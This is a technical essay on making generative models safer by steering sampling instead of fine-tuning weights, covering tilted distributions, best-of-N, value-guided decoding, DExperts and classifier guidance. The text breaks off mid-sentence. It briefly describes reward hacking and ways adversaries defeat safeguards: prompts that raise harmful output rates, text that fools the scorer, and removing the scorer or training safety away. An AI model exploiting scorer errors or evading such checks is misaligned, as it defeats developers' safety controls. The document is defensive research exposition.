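# Steering generative models at sampling time as an alternative to safety fine-tuning

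## Two ways to make a generative model safer

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of examples and produces new items of the same kind, such as text, images, video, or robot movements. Some of what it can produce is harmful. A language model may write instructions for making a weapon, and a robot's model may generate an arm movement that passes through the space where someone is standing.

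Developers have two broad ways to make unsafe outputs rarer. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further so that its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) favour safe outputs. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and alters how a program draws outputs from the model during generation. Researchers often call this "inference-time alignment" or, for images, "guidance". Both methods start from the base model, which here means the model before the safety step. A company can also steer a model that has already been fine-tuned, in which case the fine-tuned model is the base model.

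### How a model draws an output

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

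Even in ordinary use, the program has some freedom in how it picks tokens. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of these procedures, describes top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. None of these rules depends on whether the text is safe, whereas a steering method uses a safety score to intervene at the same point.

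Diffusion models, which are common for images and video, work on the entire output at once. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes sampling from them as reversing a gradual noising process. In training, developers add a random amount of noise to a real image and train a network to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from an array of random numbers and uses the network to estimate the noise in it. From that estimate it computes the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over slightly cleaner arrays, draws one, and repeats. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 steps in many experiments and got good images with as few as 25.

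A flow model also begins with noise, but its network predicts a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction each number in the array should change. The program follows that velocity in small steps until it reaches the finished output, usually without adding randomness. The array can hold things other than pixels. For a robot, it may hold the next second or so of motion, with a row for each time step and a column for each joint, so the noise becomes a short movement plan.

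### What fine-tuning changes and what steering changes

Safety fine-tuning usually starts with supervised examples. People, or another model, write good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests, and training makes those answers more probable token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights towards answers that the reward model rates highly. This stage judges whole responses and supplies negative examples as well as positive ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It widens the gap in probability between the preferred and rejected answers,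 measuring each relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

The amount of data used in fine-tuning has grown. Lambert estimates that the recipe from around the launch of ChatGPT used about 10,000 supervised examples and 100,000 prompts with paired answers, followed by reinforcement learning on a similar number of prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs. Some of the newest recipes train several specialist models and merge their skills into a final one. Most of this data teaches general usefulness, and some of it teaches safety. Each recipe produces a new set of weights, and ordinary sampling from them gives the changed behaviour.

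Steering needs a scorer, a separate function that rates outputs or partial outputs for safety. It can be a classifier, a reward model, a cost model or, for a robot, a geometric test. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sorts the methods for text into two groups. Some draw several complete answers and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N. Others work on each token: they add a multiple of the score to the token's log-probability and then rescale, so that the program picks low-scoring continuations less often. For diffusion models, the usual method nudges each denoising step in the direction that raises the score. (The word "steering" has a second use, for adding fixed vectors to a model's internal activations, which Wang and colleagues treat as a separate family from decoding methods.)

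An output filter checks a finished answer and either releases or withholds it, so a user who trips it gets a refusal message or nothing. Steering changes how the answer is chosen, moving probability from harmful outputs to other outputs. The distinction is thin, though. A program that discards each blocked answer and draws again until one passes is doing rejection sampling, and its results follow the base model's distribution restricted to what the filter accepts. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that this is trivial in principle but may be highly inefficient in practice. If one draw in ten thousand passes, the program needs ten thousand draws on average.

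### The shared objective

RLHF and many steering methods start from the same objective. Write p(x) for the probability that the base model gives to output x, q(x) for the probability under some candidate replacement, and r(x) for the score. The aim is to choose q so as to maximise

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β · KL(q‖p).

The first term is the average score of outputs drawn from q. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, measured by the KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a large β keeps q close to the base model and a small one allows q to move further away to raise the score. The penalty helps preserve the base model's fluency and knowledge. Without it, optimisation also tends to find outputs that score well only because of the scorer's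 mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

The best q has an exact formula. Define

p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

This is the tilted distribution: each output's base probability multiplied by the exponential of its scaled score, then divided by Z so that everything adds up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β · log(p*(x)/p(x)) + β · log Z. Putting this into the objective in place of r(x), the terms in log p(x) cancel, and what remains is

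J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖p*).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q equals p*, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives this short proof, and Lambert works through a longer version for language models, where every quantity also depends on the prompt. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with observing this result for language models in 2022 and traces the mathematics to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975. Notation varies between papers. In *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, Lu (2026) proves the same theorem with a β that is the inverse of the one above, so a large β there means strong steering.

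Work on both approaches names this target explicitly. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) describes the fine-tuning of a diffusion model as learning new weights that approximate a tilted distribution. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) has the tilted distribution as the ideal output of a sampler whose weights stay fixed. DPO depends on the formula too, since its derivation solves the equation for p* backwards to express the score through the model's own probabilities. (Plain supervised training is the exception. It imitates examples and has no score to tilt by.)

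In theory, the two methods differ in how they reach the target. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model's ordinary samples come close to p*. How close depends on the training data and on how well the optimisation goes, but once training ends, drawing an output takes no more computation than before. Steering tries to draw from p* directly, using p from the frozen model and r from the scorer. This is difficult because Z is a sum over every possible output, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. Tilting step by step avoids computing Z but needs a value function, which forecasts the final score from the part generated so far. Practical methods have to estimate this function.

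### An example with three answers

Suppose the base model has only three possible answers to a prompt, two safe and one harmful, and gives the harmful one a probability of 0.1. The scorer gives −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. The harmful answer's probability is then multiplied by exp(−1/0.5) = exp(−2), or about 0.135, so the normalizing constant Z is about 0.9 + 0.0135 = 0.9135.

| Answer | Base probability | Score | Base probability × exp(score/β) | Tilted probability |
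|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.657 |
| Safe answer B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.328 |
| Harmful answer | 0.1 | −1 | 0.0135 | 0.015 |

The harmful share falls from 10% to about 1.5%, while A remains exactly twice as likely as B. In general, ideal steering preserves the base model in the precise sense that outputs with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. A cruder rule, such as always giving answer A, would remove the harm completely but would also lose B. The objective penalises this heavily, giving it a value of −0.255, compared with −0.045 for the tilted distribution and −0.1 for the unchanged base model.

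A score of this kind is a soft constraint, so it makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out. A 1.5% rate still means 15 harmful answers per thousand. Lowering β to 0.1 cuts the rate to about five in a million, but not to zero. The result also depends on how likely the base model is to give the harmful answer. If a clever prompt raised that probability to 90%, the same scorer with β at 0.5 would reduce it only to about 55%.

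A hard constraint is a condition that every output must meet, which is equivalent to a score of minus infinity for harm in the formula. The harmful answer then gets probability zero, and A and B rise to two thirds and one third. Under the soft objective, this is slightly worse than the tilted distribution (−0.053 against −0.045), because with a score of only −1 for harm, removing the last 1.5% increases the divergence penalty more than it improves the expected score. Anyone who finds that ranking absurd for a serious harm has a reason to prefer hard constraints.

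Safety rules can be hard to enforce during sampling. Yang and Klein observe that a program can guarantee some rules, such as the metre of a poem, by never choosing a word that immediately breaks the rule, but that this does not work for attributes like topic or formality. Judging whether a paragraph would help somebody build a weapon seems much more like judging its topic than checking its metre. A program can use geometry to check whether a robot's planned path enters a forbidden box, but the guarantee covers only what the test measures.

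The tilt is also limited in how far it can promote good answers, because it multiplies the base model's probabilities. An answer with probability zero stays at zero, and a very rare good answer may take too many draws to find. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls this dependence on the base model's candidates a fundamental limitation of steering methods that work by sampling. The base model must give good answers enough probability to be found, a property usually called coverage.

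### Early history

The methods behind today's steering date mostly from 2019 to 2021, and safety was a side interest at first. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the gradients of small classifiers, some with only about a thousand parameters per attribute. At each token the gradients pushed the model's internal activations towards a wanted topic or sentiment, and a strength of zero left the model unchanged. In a short test with a toxicity classifier, the share of toxic outputs after adversarial trigger phrases fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results were mixed on three ordinary prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, where the share fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4% on two but rose from 8% to 10% on the third. Yang and Klein's FUDGE changed the output probabilities instead of the activations. It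 trained a classifier on unfinished text to predict whether the finished text would have the wanted attribute, then multiplied each token's probability by that prediction and renormalised. When completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, it got the metre, rhyme and sentence ending right 44% of the time, against 21% for a fine-tuned model and zero for Plug and Play, though Yang and Klein said it could not fully guarantee the attribute. For images, Dhariwal and Nichol built on work by Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. They trained a classifier on noisy pictures and added its gradient to each denoising step. They wanted sharper images of a requested class, but later safety methods were based on this "classifier guidance".

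### Where the positions part

There are serious arguments for steering the frozen model, for forbidding unsafe outputs outright, for putting safety into the weights, and for training a new model with the constraint in place from the start. These four positions differ on four questions.

- **Does steering keep the base model's distribution?** The exact tilt does, as the 2:1 ratio in the example shows. Working methods only estimate the value function, and how much their errors distort the result is a matter for measurement.
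- **How reliable is each approach?** The 1.5% assumes a scorer that is never wrong and a sampler that draws exactly from p*. Neither exists for open-ended text.
- **How does each hold up against adversaries?** An attacker can word a prompt so that the base model's harmful share rises, or search for harmful text that the scorer rates as safe. Somebody who holds the weights can simply leave the scorer out, or can train fine-tuned safety away again.
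- **What does each cost?** Fine-tuning needs a training run and then adds nothing to the price of an answer. Steering skips the run, but it pays for the scorer on every output, and often for drafts that nobody sees.

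## The case for steering text as it is written

Advocates of steering start from the formula for the tilted distribution, which contains only the base model's probabilities and a score. A developer who has both should be able to sample from that distribution, or close to it, without changing any weights. In *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, Rashid (2026) makes the practical argument that further training is costly and leaves little flexibility once a large model is in use, whereas a much smaller control model can run beside the base model and shape its outputs.

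If steering works, an operator can also choose its strength for each request by changing a number in the sampling program, whereas the strength of fine-tuning is set when the developer trains the model. A scorer that reads text could also, in principle, serve several base models. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) points out that with RLHF, developers have to repeat the reinforcement learning each time they change the reward model.

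Steering may even repair faults that fine-tuning leaves in place. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the one that reaches a given goal. Ordinary training teaches models to pick the first step at random and follow that path to its end, a shortcut that is right one time in d when there are d paths. Two reinforcement-learning methods that change the weights, REINFORCE and RPO, never did better than that, while two methods that steered the frozen model came close to perfect accuracy. The puzzle is artificial and has nothing to do with safety, but it shows that steering and fine-tuning can perform very differently even when they have the same theoretical target.

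### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest method is best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N complete drafts and doesn't need access to the token probabilities. If the scorer only separates safe from harmful and makes no mistakes, the user gets a harmful answer only when all N drafts are harmful. In the three-answer example above, where the base model gave the harmful answer 10% of the time, four drafts cut the rate to 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. If a clever prompt had raised the base model's rate to 90%, the user would still get a harmful answer about 66% of the time with four drafts.

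A short calculation shows how far this moves the model. Rank all possible answers by score and give each a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. For a single draw, u is uniform. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) under that density, which is log N + (N−1)·E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/N, the result is

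KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

This comes to 0.64 for four drafts, 1.84 for sixteen and 3.6 for a hundred. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. The formula assumes that each answer is so improbable that the program never draws the same one twice. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of them better. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. In the three-answer example with four drafts, the true divergence is about 0.10 and the bound is 0.64. For long free-form answers, each of which is very improbable, the formula is close to exact.

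Beirami and colleagues also showed that the chosen answer beats a fresh draw from the base model at most N/(N+1) of the time, or 80% for four drafts. They cite several experiments in which best-of-N achieved as good a balance between reward and divergence as reinforcement learning, or a better one. Apart from its dependence on coverage, its weakness is that it finds out that a draft has gone wrong only after paying for all of it. (A large N also gives the program more chances to find answers that fool the scorer.)

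### Forecasting the ending from the first words

A program that intervenes at each token can turn away from a bad answer early, but it has to know where each token is likely to lead. FUDGE, the method from 2021 described above, gets this from Bayes' rule. The probability of the next token, given that the finished text will be safe, is proportional to

P(token | text so far) × P(finished text is safe | text so far + token).

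The base model supplies the first factor and a small classifier supplies the second. To train the classifier, Yang and Klein cut each example text at every possible point and labelled each fragment with the outcome of the whole text. The effect shows in one of their couplets, where a line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the program could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

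To save computation, the program considers just the base model's 200 most likely tokens at each step. It needs only the base model's output probabilities, so a developer can swap in any other model that divides text into the same tokens.

An example with two tokens shows how this differs from other ways of using a forecast. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write token a or token b next. If it writes a, 90% of the possible endings are safe, and if it writes b, 50% are. A safe ending scores 1 and a harmful one 0, and the strength is 2. (Strength is 1/β in the earlier notation.)

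| Rule | Weight on a | Weight on b | Resulting probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on a safe ending | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Exact tilt: average of the exponentiated scores | 0.9e² + 0.1 = 6.75 | 0.5e² + 0.5 = 4.19 | 62% |
| Exponential of the average score | e^1.8 = 6.05 | e^1.0 = 2.72 | 69% |

The first rule, FUDGE's, excludes harmful endings altogether, which corresponds to an infinitely strong tilt. The other two use the same strength and the same forecasts, and differ only in whether they average before or after taking the exponential. Because the exponential function curves upwards, averaging last gives a larger result, and the difference is greatest when the outcome is most uncertain. Averaging last raises the weight of token b, whose outcome is a coin toss, by 54%, but raises the weight of token a, whose outcome is nearly certain, by only 12%.

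The exact tilt accounts for the steering still to come. If the program writes *b*, it will keep favouring safe endings and reach one 88% of the time instead of 50%, so *b* is less dangerous than the raw forecast indicates. The third rule values *b* as though steering stopped at this token. If both rules handle the ending correctly, the third rule produces a harmful text 4.7% of the time and the exact tilt 5.5%. The third rule is slightly safer here, but it moves further from the base model than the objective justifies. The gap widens as steering gets stronger. At a strength of 10, the probability of *a* is 64% under the exact tilt and 98% under the third rule, which nearly eliminates *b* even though half of its endings were harmless.

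The shortcut matters because a well-known method uses it. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a network called a prefix scorer to predict the average final score if the base model continues from the text so far. The program multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of λ times that prediction, where λ sets the steering strength. Mudgal and colleagues prove that this is optimal for an objective that weighs expected score against divergence separately at each token, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than RLHF's whole-answer objective.

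Zhou and colleagues show that, when the target is defined over the whole answer, the right quantity to guide by is (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ · score)], where E averages over the base model's possible endings. They also construct simple cases in which guiding by the plain average fails to maximise the reward or drifts too far from the base model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same decomposition, in which these "soft" values split the whole-answer target exactly into token-by-token probabilities if they are available for every unfinished text.

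The soft value changes with λ, so a network trained to predict it at one strength gives wrong values at another. This makes it harder to set a different strength for each request. Zhou and colleagues instead train the network to predict the whole distribution of final scores, from which the program can compute the soft value at any strength. When the score is either safe or harmful, the probability of a safe ending describes the whole distribution. A classifier like FUDGE's already provides that probability, so the correct rule needs nothing beyond the classifier. The exact weight for a token with safety forecast p is p·e^λ + (1 − p). In mathematics tests, Zhou and colleagues got higher accuracy than earlier value-guided methods with less divergence, and they used a value network of one billion parameters to steer a model of 70 billion.

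### How controlled decoding performed

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, the smallest in a family of Google models from 2023, so their experiments are now mostly of historical interest. But they tested each of the advocates' claims directly and got mixed results.

Steering token by token improved helpfulness and harmlessness only a little. A "blockwise" version did much better. It draws K continuations of a fixed number of tokens, keeps the one the prefix scorer rates highest, and repeats until the answer is complete. It still did not match best-of-N on this task. One likely reason is that the prefix scorers were not accurate enough. On finished answers in the test data, they matched human preferences about 63% of the time, against 71% for the reward model used to train them. When the task was instead scored by reply length, which can be measured without noise, the blockwise version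 with six candidates did as well as best-of-N with fifty.

The claim about flexibility was better supported. When the program steered for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, replies grew longer. Mudgal and colleagues added a second scorer that penalised length and adjusted the balance between the two scorers during generation, without retraining, though holding length constant reduced the gain in quality. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* automates a similar choice, between reward and safety cost, and passes the combined score to whichever sampler a developer prefers. Mudgal and colleagues also steered a model that had already been fine-tuned with DPO. The combination with eight candidates did about as well as steering alone with thirty-two, which suggests that the two approaches can complement each other.

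To test whether one scorer can serve several models, they moved the prefix scorer to two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it still performed about as well as best-of-N. This is encouraging, but all three models belong to one family. In theory, a value function predicts how a particular model will continue a text, and another model may continue it differently. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that the function therefore needs new training samples for each new base model. It seems reasonable to expect a scorer to transfer well between similar models and less well between dissimilar ones, but the PaLM 2 experiments can't show how different the models can be before transfer fails.

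### Steering with an expert and an anti-expert

Another way to obtain token scores is to compare two small language models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained an "expert" on non-toxic internet comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. The new probability of each token is proportional to

P(token) × (P⁺(token) / P⁻(token))^α,

where P is the base model, P⁺ the expert, P⁻ the anti-expert and α the strength. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is the factor by which the token changes the odds that the text comes from the non-toxic collection. A word that is three times as common in the toxic model's continuation therefore loses probability even if it isn't offensive in itself. Liu and colleagues first restrict the choice to tokens that the base model considers reasonably likely, so that the two small models can't promote nonsense.

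In a test on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts, steering cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 52% to 13%, as judged by an automatic classifier. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on non-toxic text reduced it only to 36%. Steering made the text somewhat less fluent, raising its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger language model, from 25 to 32. Experts built from the smallest GPT-2 reduced toxicity just as well but raised perplexity to 38.

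Liu and colleagues then applied the same pair of scorers to a second model, a version of GPT-3 whose weights they never saw. The interface revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, yet the toxic share fell from 52% to 11%. Even when the scorers were built from about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, the method matched the best earlier steering method the researchers had tested. However, the result concerns overtly offensive language, which is often visible in individual words, whereas instructions for making a poison can be polite throughout.

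### The problem of scoring unfinished answers

Many developers already own a reward model from RLHF, and the temptation is to use it directly. ARGS does so. At each step the program takes the base model's k most likely tokens, appends each in turn to the text so far, has the reward model score the result, and computes

token score = base model's output for the token + w × reward of the text including the token.

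It then takes the token with the highest total or samples in proportion to the exponentiated totals. Khanov and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, using ten candidates per step. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with ordinary decoding, and GPT-4 rated the steered answers as good or better in 64% of comparisons. The reward gain is partly circular, because the same reward model steered and scored the text. Average reward fell again when the weight w was raised past a certain point. Khanov and colleagues suspected that heavy steering favours short-term reward over the answer as a whole.

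Rashid and colleagues proved that reward models have a more basic fault. Developers train them on pairs of finished answers, and the training loss depends only on the difference between the two final scores, so a reward model can minimise this loss perfectly and still assign any values to unfinished text. In their extreme example, every unfinished answer gets a score of zero and the real score appears only at the last token. A program that steers with this reward model samples exactly as the unsteered model would until the final token, when it is too late to change the rest of the answer.

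The theorem shows what can happen but not how often it does. Real reward models are neural networks, and what they learn from complete answers may carry over to incomplete ones, though recent measurements suggest that it carries over poorly. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, ran ARGS on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The average reward on harmful requests improved a little, from −6.5 to −3.5, but on ordinary instructions it dropped from 1.8 to −9.6. Steering with a network trained to score unfinished text raised the average to 16.3 on harmful requests and 5.5 on ordinary instructions.

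The standard reply to this objection is to train the scorer on unfinished text. FUDGE and Controlled Decoding did this from the start, training their scorers to predict the outcome from each fragment. Rashid and colleagues propose a version that works from ordinary preference data. They cut both answers in a pair at the same point and train the reward model to prefer the opening of the better one. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the difference between the two scores gives the probability that the first opening belongs to a winning answer and the second to a losing one. This holds even though the method looks crude, since two answers may begin almost identically.

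The method still doesn't reproduce the RLHF optimum. Rashid and colleagues show that its token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies, one for texts of the current length and one for texts a token shorter. Computing the exact probabilities from a single policy would require summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. They present the ratio as a tradeoff that makes the method feasible to run.

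In the 2024 experiments, the new scorer's gain over ARGS depended on the task. When GPT-2 Large summarised online posts, the average reward was 2.36 with the new scorer and 1.57 with ARGS. Reinforcement learning reached 2.41, DPO 0.81 and best-of-ten 2.2. The task closest to safety was a dialogue task about helpful and harmless answers, using Llama-2-7B. Although the new scorer is sound in theory, its advantage over ARGS on this task was within the margin of error (−0.88 against −0.97), and best-of-ten scored far higher, at 0.17.

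Later work has refined the scorers. *GenARM* (2024) makes the reward model a next-token predictor, so that it produces a reward for each token directly. Rashid describes a reward model that scores the whole vocabulary in one call instead of calling the model separately for each candidate. This cut the average time to write a summary from 19.4 seconds to 2.99.

Another approach is to score only complete answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, start with the best of four complete answers and then revise it. The program picks a cut point, keeps everything before it, and has the base model write a new ending. If the new answer scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, the program still accepts it with probability exp(−λ × the drop in score). This is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of sampling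 from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. Because the base model proposes each new ending, its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule, which depends only on the scores. In the long run, the answers follow the tilted distribution.

A practical run stops after a limited number of revisions, so it only approximates that distribution. Even so, steering raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction training, from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows instructions. Across five pairs of models, steering also made the base models behave more like their instruction-tuned counterparts. Average similarity rose from 0.256 to 0.385, which is still far from a full match.

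### Steering only at decisive tokens

The token-by-token methods described so far intervene at every token. In a paper that first appeared in February 2026, Hu and colleagues argue that this is wasteful and can do harm, because the scorer's errors then affect even tokens that the base model would have chosen well. Their method, sparse junction steering, intervenes only where the base model is uncertain. At each step it computes the entropy of the next-token distribution, −Σ P · log P, which is low when one token has most of the probability and high when the probability is spread over several. If the entropy is above a threshold, the method multiplies the ten most likely tokens' probabilities by the exponential of a value network's forecast; otherwise it samples from the base model as usual.

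Choosing which tokens to steer by entropy worked better across nearly the whole range than choosing them at random, steering only the opening of the answer, or using the model's attention patterns. The best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens, with an entropy threshold near 1.0 for models of different sizes and families. Harmful requests needed more intervention than ordinary ones because they left the base model more uncertain, and the decisive tokens tended to come early in the answer. Steering about 20% of tokens was enough to match best-of-eight in most settings.

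The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. Hu and colleagues compared the steered base models with the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. The table gives GPT-4o's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, of the responses to 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions.

| Model and test | Base model | Instruction-tuned version | Base, all tokens steered | Base, selected tokens steered |
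|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary instructions | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary instructions | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary instructions | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

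For Qwen3, this is the strongest evidence so far that steering can stand in for fine-tuning. The steered base models match or beat the instruction-tuned versions on both tests, and leaving some tokens unsteered barely affects the results. However, the result for harmful requests to Qwen3-4B depends on the judge, as a separate reward model ranked the instruction-tuned version first, at 17.9 against 15.5 for the steered model. That reward model comes from the same series as the one that supplied the value network's training scores, so any bias would probably favour steering.

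Steering still required some training. Hu and colleagues trained each value network on about 117,000 scored answers, many of them about safety, which took a few hours on one processor. In the main tests, the network was as large as the model it steered. They also report good results using a 4-billion-parameter network to steer Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Earlier value networks had to predict the final score at every token, and Hu and colleagues found that the predictions became nearly flat after the first few words. Their rule requires only that the average prediction over an answer equal its final score. This lets values vary from token to token, but many different sets of values then fit the training data equally well, which is close to the fault Rashid and colleagues found in ARGS. In practice, the looser rule did better, raising the average reward on harmful requests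 from 13.0 to 16.3 for Qwen3-1.7B. The network's predictions also fell much more sharply when Hu and colleagues inserted a nonsense phrase in the middle of an answer.

The Llama results are less favourable. Hu and colleagues describe steered Llama models as equal to the instruction-tuned versions on safety, but GPT-4o rated the steered 3-billion-parameter model 5.33 and its instruction-tuned version 9.04. They attribute Llama's remaining gap on other tasks to the base model's weak prose, and their samples suggest why steering had fewer suitable responses to draw on. Asked for help with hacking into a company's database, the unsteered Qwen3-4B base model refused and introduced itself as a language model made by OpenAI, evidently because its original training data included many assistant-style refusals. The smaller Llama base model answered the same request with repetitive remarks about what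 assistants are for. Because steering depends on coverage, its success with Qwen3 is partly due to what Alibaba put into the training data.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some tokens matter a great deal even when the base model is nearly certain of them. The entropy rule can miss these tokens. When the model assigns nearly all its probability to a harmful next token, its entropy is low, and the program lets it continue.

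## The case for guiding diffusion models with gradients

A program that steers text has to choose among separate tokens, so it usually scores several candidates and compares them. A diffusion model's unfinished output is an array of continuous numbers, and small changes to them change the score slightly. If the scorer is differentiable, as neural networks are, one backward pass gives the gradient, the direction of change that raises the score fastest. Classifier guidance adds this gradient to each denoising step. Its advocates make the same case for it as for steering text, and add that an operator can combine several safety rules by summing their gradients.

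### From Bayes' rule to a denoising step

Write x_t for the array at noise level t, x_0 for the finished output and y for a wanted property, such as "this image is safe". Bayes' rule gives

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to x_t then removes p(y), which doesn't depend on x_t:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

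The left side is the gradient that a model trained only on outputs with the property would have to learn. The base model already supplies the first term on the right, called the "score function", because the noise its network predicts is proportional to −∇ log p(x_t). A classifier supplies the second term. If both terms are exact, the finished samples follow the base model's distribution restricted to outputs with the property.

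The classifier has to work on noisy images, because x_t looks like static for much of the process, and the output of a classifier trained only on finished photographs would mean little there. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained theirs on noisy images. Such a classifier learns to estimate the probability of the property, averaged over all the finished images that x_t could still become. FUDGE makes the same kind of estimate from a fragment of text.

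In practice, developers multiply the classifier's gradient by a guidance scale γ. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) describes this as targeting p(x_t) · p(y | x_t)^γ at each noise level. Suppose the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.9 and another 0.5. With γ = 1, guidance raises the first image's probability relative to the second by a factor of 1.8. With γ = 5, the factor is 1.8⁵, or about 19. This resembles the tilted distribution with log p(y | x) as the score and β = 1/γ, but the match is only approximate when γ ≠ 1, because the classifier averages over the possible final images before its probability is raised to the power γ. A large scale gives outputs that show the property more clearly but vary less.

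### Guidance without a classifier

Training a second network on noisy data is inconvenient, and a classifier knows only a fixed list of classes. Ho and Salimans removed it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). Rearranging the equation above gives

∇ log p(y | x_t) = ∇ log p(x_t | y) − ∇ log p(x_t),

so a model that can denoise both with and without a caption already contains an implicit classifier. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes the training: developers occasionally replace the caption with an empty one, so that a single network learns both tasks. At each step the sampling program runs the network both ways and combines the two noise predictions:

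guided noise = ε(x_t, no caption) + s · [ε(x_t, caption) − ε(x_t, no caption)].

With s = 1, this is the ordinary captioned prediction, and a larger s overshoots it. The resulting images usually look better than those guided by a separate classifier. *Generative Models* (2026) attributes this to the fact that a classifier can ignore most of an image and still get the label right, whereas a captioned diffusion model has to learn to account for the whole image.

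The same arithmetic can push an image away from a caption. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) uses it to steer Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, away from a written description of inappropriate content. Schramowski and colleagues also built a set of test prompts and found that Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images even for prompts that didn't mention such content.

### Replacing the classifier with a penalty

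Captions can't express every safety rule. "Keep ten centimetres from the table" is a geometric condition that a robot's model may never have seen in words. Energy guidance handles it with a penalty function E(x), called an energy, that is high for bad outputs and low for good ones. The target becomes

p*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λE(x)),

where λ sets the strength. This is the tilted distribution again, with −E as the score and λ in place of 1/β. The exact correction at noise level t is

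∇ log E[exp(−λE(x_0)) | x_t],

where the outer E[ ] averages over the finished outputs that x_t could become. Computing that average would mean finishing the generation many times at every step.

Most methods use a shortcut, which makes a plug-in estimate by scoring one guess of the finished output in place of the average over all of them. Each step then goes as follows:

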